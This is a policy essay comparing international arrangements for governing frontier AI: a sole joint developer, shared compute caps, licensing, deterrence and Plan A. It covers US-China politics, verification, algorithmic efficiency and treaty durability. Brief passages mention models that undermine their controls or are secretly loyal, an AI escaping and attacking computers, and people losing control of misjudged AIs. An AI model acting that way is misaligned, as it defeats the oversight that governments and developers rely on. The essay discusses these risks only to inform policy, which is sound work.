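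The evaluators could still provide useful evidence for a licensing regime. They can see whether a company follows its safety procedures, and an American regulator could check their redacted findings in private. A company that wanted to lie would also have to deceive experienced people who talk to its staff. Apollo's work on whether training encourages a model to undermine its controls could also help members of a joint project, although detecting a model secretly loyal to one manager would require different tests.

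Under a cap, METR's access to training data could help expose a false declaration. But METR's assessment did not search for undeclared chips, and evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't vouch for a government laboratory elsewhere in the country. Transluce's terms would be particularly unsuitable for a treaty, because they bar it from writing about the unreleased models that a foreign government would worry about most.

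Governments could give foreign inspectors direct access, as MIRI's agreement would when American and Chinese officials jointly approve a training run. They could instead ask for less information, such as whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A yes-or-no answer to that question reveals little that a competitor could copy. An AI system might one day examine the confidential records and report only that answer, if both governments first agreed to trust it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach as promising but underexplored.

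## Whether governments and companies would agree

Inspectors can check only what governments let them see, and a government will open its data centres only if it expects to gain. The table shows the main thing each party would give up under each arrangement and what it would get in return. The first row assumes the sole developer follows MacAskill's plan.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Allies in the chip supply chain | Other countries | Leading AI companies |
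|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole international developer | Full control, for allies' money and supplies | Its own frontier developers, for a minority share | Freedom to sell to anyone, for votes | The right to build frontier AI, for access and profits | Their frontier business, for contracts or shares |
| Shared cap | Some or all of its lead, for a slower China | Faster progress, for a slower United States | Some sales, for lower risk | Better AI for a time, for lower risk | Sales of better models, for freedom to be careful |
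| Licensing regime | Freedom to set its own rules, for similar rules abroad | Some secrecy, for chips and foreign markets | Sales to uncertified countries, for influence over the rules | The cost of a regulator, for tested products | Time and some releases, for access to markets |
| Mutual deterrence | Safe data centres, for freedom from treaties | Safe data centres, for a way to stop an American breakthrough | Safe factories, for nothing certain | Some security, for nothing certain | Safe equipment, for freedom from caps |
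| Tiered regime | Sole control of the most advanced AI, for a surviving national industry | Work above the line, for a surviving national industry | Freedom to sell to anyone, for votes and some AI of their own | Work above the line, for access to the results | Their most advanced work, for everything below the line |

Mutual deterrence is the only proposal that doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement. Licensing would require governments to give up less than the other three, because every country could keep its own companies and let them build more capable systems. A sole developer would require them to give up the most, particularly the United States, which would have to stop its leading companies from doing frontier work or hire them for the project.

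### What might bring the United States into a joint project

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill lists reasons for the US government to join and threats that other countries could make if it refused.

Sharing the cost gives the United States a good reason to join an international project only if the alternative is a purely national one. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10 per cent, the United States would pay about $580 billion of a $1 trillion training run and the other founders about $420 billion. But private investors now pay for most frontier training, so the American government would take on a huge new expense.

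Voters might also object. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Roughly two-thirds of people there oppose building more of them, according to a poll cited by García Herrero (2026) in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion.

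A joint project might recruit researchers more easily. Foreign researchers may not want to help build AGI that would leave their own countries powerless, and some of the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project. MacAskill thinks international control would reassure both groups and make them more willing to accept strict security. Other countries could also threaten to ban their citizens from working for American AI projects, but this threat is weak because a democracy would struggle to enforce the ban on people who already live in California.

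Chips are the best incentive allies could offer the United States, and withholding them is the most credible threat. Allies could promise it priority access to new chips and help to expand production, or they could refuse to supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need, as MIRI notes in a post on LessWrong.

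However, chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group. American allies also rely on the United States for chip designs and military protection. A single small country would probably not dare to make this threat. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, which would make the threat more believable.

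Threats to restrict market access are fairly credible because the European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a model. But Germany and the Netherlands cannot set their own trade policy, so they would need support from the rest of the European Union. Carrying out the threats would also deprive European businesses of tools they depend on.

The remaining threats are weaker. MacAskill suggests that other democracies could threaten to build AGI themselves, but only if it is still many years away. Since 2022, all countries other than the United States and China have together received only about a quarter as much AI computing power as the United States. He also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war, but countries such as Canada and the Netherlands are not going to bomb the United States. China might conceivably attack an American project, but an agreement among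 the nine founders would do little to remove that danger.

MacAskill accepts that many of these demands look far-fetched now. He expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power to whoever builds it. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

MacAskill's argument depends on what American leaders believe. If they think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, cost-sharing will appeal to them, but they will have less reason to put $1 trillion into one project. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much larger costs, and their allies' threats will become more plausible. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but he also thinks the first case is more likely to occur. A president who expected an intelligence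 explosion would also have a stronger reason to keep control of it for the United States.

### Leaving China out

MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. He has good reason to think so. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A president could present a project with eight friendly countries as a way to protect that lead, but could hardly do so if the project gave China a founder's vote on who received the model weights.

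China could join later, but on poor terms. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the equity for sale, it would be more than 10 percentage points short of the share needed to block a major decision. The founder-consent rule would not help, because it counts only founders. Chinese companies would also need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP from an organisation in which the United States had most of the votes. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position in 1946.

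The penalty for refusing would be the loss of AI-related trade, but China has already lost much of that trade. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

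China would gain little by joining the project and would lose less by staying out than the plan suggests. If China stayed out, the project could end the race among American companies while the race with China continued. Making China a founder would do far more to end racing, but the United States might then never approve the project.

### A cap that China could accept

A shared cap would let China keep its own companies, but negotiators would still have to settle who stays ahead. In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. To secure a mutual deal, they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

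If this assessment of China is right, China would reject the cap that best suits the United States, a percentage limit on research computing. Such a limit would preserve America's large advantage for as long as the limit lasted. China would much prefer a fixed ceiling. Its companies might reach that ceiling within months of American ones if they could get enough chips, and the United States would then lose its lead in models.

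A trade threat would make refusing more expensive for China, but China can make such threats too. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-technology products. This cut supplies to the United States and other countries, the journalist Huizhong Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. By May 2026 the United States had eased some controls on AI chips and China had suspended its rare-earth controls until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was already changing American chip policy.

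The two governments have also tended to keep trade and AI apart. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a new Board of Trade that appears to cover "non-sensitive goods" and leave out advanced chips and AI. Goldstein and Salib's plan would link trade and AI again, which could endanger the tariff cuts both presidents want.

Restricting chip sales may be the best threat the United States can make, because it has already shown that it will accept the lost sales. But restrictions give China a reason to negotiate only if Washington offers to lift them in return for an agreement. If the controls are meant to keep China behind no matter what it does, China has a reason to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice for American policy between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them more strictly,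 and rates a middle path as more likely than either.

The larger difficulty is that the American government does not currently want the deal. When Trump and Xi met in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A threat is unlikely to make China slow down if it comes from a country that does not intend to slow down itself.

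### Could fear unite the rivals?

MIRI's agreement would require both countries to give up much more than a moderate cap would, so they would need a stronger motive to accept it. *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a shared threat can provide one, citing wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects that stopping superintelligence would cost far less.

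These cases show that rivals can make great sacrifices to cooperate when they fear something else more than each other. But in most of them the enemy had already attacked. Governments might get no such warning from superintelligence, or might get it too late. The allies of 1941 also had nothing to gain from a German victory, whereas a government may hope to control superintelligence and grow rich from it. MIRI acknowledges that people could object that superintelligence is not a clear, external or defeatable threat, but it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

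In the scenario that MIRI finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Public statements in 2026 fell well short of this. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Chinese officials may also be wary of the Cold War precedent. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its columnist mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

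MIRI has a better answer to the objection that every country would have to join. It argues in its LessWrong post that a coalition of the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries could deny everyone else the hardware. Other countries would find it extremely hard to copy the supply chain, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Coalition members would stop their citizens from helping forbidden projects abroad and pay former AI developers to do safer research.

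Other countries would have practical reasons to join. They could use the coalition's supervised computers for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, partly to stop their companies from undercutting those that obeyed the rules. They would also face sanctions and, if they tried to build superintelligence, sabotage. These reasons are quite convincing for a country with few chips and no frontier developer, because it would be giving up something it could not easily do anyway.

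Perhaps a dozen governments would have to agree, rather than nearly 200. But the United States and China are among them, and MIRI itself says that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail because the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

### What the companies want

Goldstein and Salib note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

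OpenAI has been open to both a joint project and a cap since at least 2023, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested both in *Governance of superintelligence*. Governments could create a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year, with a new international organisation backing the limit. This organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and could inspect powerful systems, require audits, restrict deployment and slow every developer at once. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for evolving limits named no outside body to enforce them.

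AI developers have good reasons to prefer a cap to a joint project. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had equal chances of winning a single contract from MacAskill's project, each would have a two-in-three chance of having to stop frontier work and receiving non-voting shares as compensation. Hiring all three would make them easier to persuade, though they might then race each other inside the project. Nvidia might welcome the project's enormous chip orders, but MIRI's limits would destroy much of the market for its chips.

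Like countries, companies would disagree about whether a cap should be a percentage or a fixed ceiling. But almost any company would rather follow a rule that also binds its competitors than have to keep a promise alone.

Some campaigners want governments to go further than the companies have suggested. Aguirre calls for licences before both development and release, and for a halt to recursive self-improvement. But Trump opposes even weaker international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI.

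### What anyone has accepted

Governments and companies did reach several agreements in late 2026, besides the voluntary White House Accord:

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | The United States and China | Talks about AI's risks and benefits, and a way to tell each other about incidents |
| Joint statement, 22 September | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission | A call for mandatory testing, common standards and possibly a new international body |
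| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" |

The American and Chinese governments both confirmed the incident channel in nearly the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help prevent a war if, for example, an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers by accident. But public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The wider dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race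 with China* (2026) points out.

The Shenzhen agreement is also vague. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" guardrails meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions and said competition between the two countries would not affect it. A rule that a person must approve a major attack would not stop either country from building the most powerful AI it could.

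The 21-country statement goes furthest towards international control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signers call for mandatory tests before release, with outside experts getting enough access to judge the risks. The signers also ask UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Together, these measures would be close to an international licensing regime, but the signers have agreed only to call for them.

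Four of MacAskill's proposed founders signed: Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. The absence of the United States and China matters most because together they have most of the world's AI computing power. Britain may still play a part, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency.

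France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call's phrase "where appropriate" gives companies considerable freedom to decide when outsiders may test their models.

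On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This would be very fast. Intelsat's first agreement took two years, even though most of the negotiators were allies and the United States wanted the organisation to exist. At the UN two months before Guterres's call, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

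No government has endorsed a sole international developer. The United States and China have not accepted a shared cap on training, a licence that either country could lose, or foreign inspectors in their data centres. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on its worst dangers, and that is roughly what happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

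## How long each arrangement could last

Even if the United States and China both signed an agreement, it could fail later. Better training methods could make its limits meaningless even if everyone obeyed them. A member could leave and build what the agreement forbids. Or the agreement could hold for decades with no safe way to end it.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A compute cap limits how much arithmetic goes into a model, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits models that would once have taken

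C × g^t

operations. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a g of 3, developers could after three years train models that used to take 2.7 × 10^25.

Estimates of g vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, g was about 1.9. The figure for the leading companies is probably higher, because the experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per model and left out secret methods and reinforcement learning. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

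The last column of the table uses Grok 4, which took about 500 times as much computing to train as a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

| Efficiency gain a year (g) | What a fixed cap permits after three years | How often the cap must halve to stay equally strict | Time before a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits a model like Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7 times as much | Every 13 months | 9.7 years |
| 3 | 27 times as much | Every 7.6 months | 5.7 years |
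| 10 | 1,000 times as much | Every 3.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 60 | 216,000 times as much | Every 2 months | 1.5 years |

Lowering the cap solves only part of the problem, because the same gains help people with small, unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After three years with a g of 3, the same chips could train an equally good model in 67 days.

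MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. A low cap might also slow this research on its own, since the value of many improvements only becomes clear in large experiments. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about a US-Chinese agreement, estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a cap removed that share, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12 per cent, and it would take more than 50 years before a model trained under the cap could match Grok 4. This is only one person's guess, but it shows why nobody can predict how long a strict cap would last from the rate of progress in an unrestricted industry.

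AI could also raise g by doing more of the research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Suppose g is 3 in the first year, 9 in the second and 81 in the third. After three years, a fixed cap would permit 2,187 times as much, compared with 27 times if g stayed at 3.

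### How often governments would have to revise the limit

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. On METR's tests, which are mostly software tasks, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, if governments reviewed a limit once a year, models could do tasks ten times longer by the next meeting. If they met every two months, the increase would be about 50 per cent. If they needed two years to negotiate a change, as Intelsat's founders did for their first agreement, the increase would be a hundredfold.

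These increases come from larger training runs as well as better methods, so a compute cap would slow them. They are a better guide to what would happen under a cap too high to restrain anyone.

The pace of progress can also change suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI's proposed limits came in steps of 0.02, a company would reach a new limit every 11 months at the old pace and every 47 days at the new one, which would leave very little time to study one model before the next.

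The LessWrong user gw (2026) doubts in *gw's Shortform* that this pace will last. gw notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation is plausible, so governments should not assume another sevenfold acceleration. But a treaty would also have to cope with bursts like this one, and a yearly review might come after the burst was over.

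A limit on perplexity, the measure proposed in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can also accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning.

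Whatever measure a treaty uses, it matters what happens to the cap when the parties disagree. Under MIRI's agreement, the cap stays where it is if the United States and China disagree, so a country that wants a looser limit only has to wait. A treaty could instead cut the cap by two-thirds each year, matching a g of 3, unless both countries voted to keep it. A country that wanted to go faster would then need the other's vote.

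### What governments could not undo

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks in his August 2026 paper how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He sorts the dangers by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need far less computing; training or releasing a dangerous model |
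| Difficult | Untracked chips in many countries; more countries able to make chips; training across scattered sites; a society that depends on AI |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment; lobbying by AI companies; refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |

Training a dangerous model is almost irreversible because a country that deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Training also spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves earlier versions. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once it exists, inspectors would have to watch very small clusters.

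Barnett doesn't say when the point of no return will come, because he thinks nobody can identify it in advance, and he concludes that governments should act early. By itself, this argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is much more persuasive for cheap measures, such as tracking chips, putting location checks in new ones and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. Those measures would help with a cap, a licence or a monopoly, and governments could drop them if AI turned out to be less dangerous than he fears.

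His point about deletion is a problem for a joint developer. MacAskill's project would eventually build superintelligence, and MAGIC might build very capable systems if it could prove them safe. If either project broke up, its members could divide the buildings and money, but none could be sure the others hadn't kept copies of the models.

### Leaving a cap and leaving a monopoly

A developer that leaves an agreement to cap training runs keeps its staff, its chips, and models trained just below the limit. If the cap were the size of Grok 4's training run, a company with as many chips as OpenAI had in late 2025 could leave and complete a run ten times larger in 83 days.

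A country that leaves a monopoly starts further behind. Its companies may still have many chips for serving customers, but they have not trained a frontier model since the monopoly began, and the joint project has better models and methods. If the project's largest training run used 10^28 FLOP, the same fleet would need 166 days just to repeat it.

| Arrangement | What a departing country keeps | What it loses or lacks |
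|---|---|---|
| Shared cap | Frontier staff, chips and models near the limit | Little, unless others cut off its trade |
| Licensing regime | Frontier staff, chips and its approved models | New chips from members, and their markets |
| Tiered regime | National developers and their models | The joint laboratory's best models |
| Monopoly, ordinary member | Chips that serve customers, and returning staff | Recent frontier models and experience |
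| Monopoly, main host | Half of the project's data centres, and probably many of its engineers | The other half, and perhaps the keys to the weights |

The last row is the most important exception. Under Forethought's plan, the monopoly would make breakout hardest for the members least able to attempt it. The United States would host half of the project's computing power, while the other eight founders would host about 6 per cent each on average. The Netherlands could therefore leave with very little, whereas the United States could leave with more computing power than any other country, and the leading companies are already American.

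Mutual deterrence has no members to leave, and it fails when one side can protect or hide its project.

80,000 Hours' interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a way to make leaving a cap less attractive. If the agreement broke down, each side would lose the computing power it had built since signing. Either each side would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the data centres would be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The other side could destroy them there without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war.

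This would remove much of what a departing country could use to race ahead, but not older chips, trained engineers or copied models. It would also give each government the power to wreck an economy that had come to depend on those data centres. That might deter a breakout, but it would make a false alarm extremely damaging.

### The naval caps of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty shows how a cap can hold and how it can fail. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries would not start any for ten years. The three largest navies scrapped ships they had built or begun, and the battleship race stopped.

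The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not how many cruisers a navy could build. Navies began building cruisers right up to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a total, and governments did not cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the London treaty of 1930. AI companies under a perplexity cap would be doing much the same thing if they moved their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

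Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited Japan to 60 per cent of the American tonnage when they wanted 70. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and kept its true size secret. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice.

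The Washington Naval Treaty's cap on battleships lasted nearly 15 years, longer than many AI proposals would need. When Japan left, other navies had years to respond because battleships take so long to build. An AI developer could complete a forbidden training run in months, so requiring two years' notice of withdrawal would be useless unless inspectors stayed until the notice period ended. Japan also resented being held to a lower ratio than the United States and Britain, and China could object to percentage caps on AI for the same reason, since they would keep it permanently behind the United States.

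### Does MIRI's halt have an exit?

Scher and colleagues set no date for ending their halt and no schedule for raising the cap. "Plan A" in *AI 2040* has both. It delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while companies keep building more capable AI under an agreement between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its description of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" towards superintelligence.

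Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by people and by AIs from other companies and countries.
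4. Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy.

The plan's supporters have several reasons not to wait much longer. International agreements can break down or expire. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran within three years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Inspectors might also miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and according to the scenario, a secret project using them could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. Training will also get cheaper, and AI might help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.

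Plan A's supporters complain that MIRI's proposal offers no comparable way out of the halt. MIRI's defenders answer that the agreement creates a body that can change the limits once researchers produce good evidence of safety, and that future experts will be better placed to write the details. This is a fair answer about procedure, but it doesn't explain where the evidence would come from, since the halt would also restrict much of the research that might produce it.

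The main disagreement is over whether AI can become useful enough to help solve alignment while people can still control it. Plan A works only if it can. Many supporters of a halt expect that an AI able to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust, in which case Plan A would lead governments to build the systems they were trying to avoid. But if people could control such an AI, a halt would deny researchers their best tool.

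A longer halt could give people time to find another route. One commenter on *AI 2040* suggested using it to make humans more intelligent. One of the scenario's writers replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by a large amount was very unlikely even in 60 years. The AI Futures Project still considers a longer halt, "Plan S", a serious option that might be better than Plan A.

Such a halt could rely on a fixed cap for only a limited time, because more efficient algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained under it. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP to last 30 years before it permitted a model like Grok 4, algorithmic efficiency could improve by only about 23 per cent a year. Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, but it needs to do so for a much shorter time. One contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let algorithms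 improve, and thinks this might provide 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Both plans would be at risk if someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. If American and Chinese officials both knew the method, each government could run it secretly, and the agreement would survive only if each feared losing control enough to hold back without being able to check that the other was doing the same. Plan A's last step is also risky, because people who wrongly judged the AIs to be aligned might be unable to take back control.

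### Would a temporary monopoly dissolve itself?

MacAskill's deadline of five years after AGI, or 2045, is for a new agreement, not for ending the monopoly. Intelsat lost its monopoly because its members and customers could turn to other systems, whereas the AI project's members would have agreed not to build any.

The voting rules would make the single international project hard to break up. Amending the treaty, releasing the weights and passing the project's intellectual property to private companies all require two-thirds of the votes. With at least 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could block all three. It would also have the most to lose from a breakup, because it would receive the largest share of the profits and have the most influence over the world's best AI.

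The United States might still agree to end the monopoly if it feared that a future president would misuse it, or if other members threatened to withhold chips. That threat would weaken once the project had AI that could design and manufacture chips. Members would therefore do better to agree on the terms of the break-up before AGI, while they still depended on one another.

The project's members could raise the 10^27 FLOP threshold for outside developers in stages after AGI, if the project had found a reliable way to control its models and had shared it. Several developers would then approach the frontier gradually, instead of all starting to race on the day the treaty expired. Plan A avoids much of this problem by keeping several companies at similar levels from the beginning, so there would be no single project to give up.
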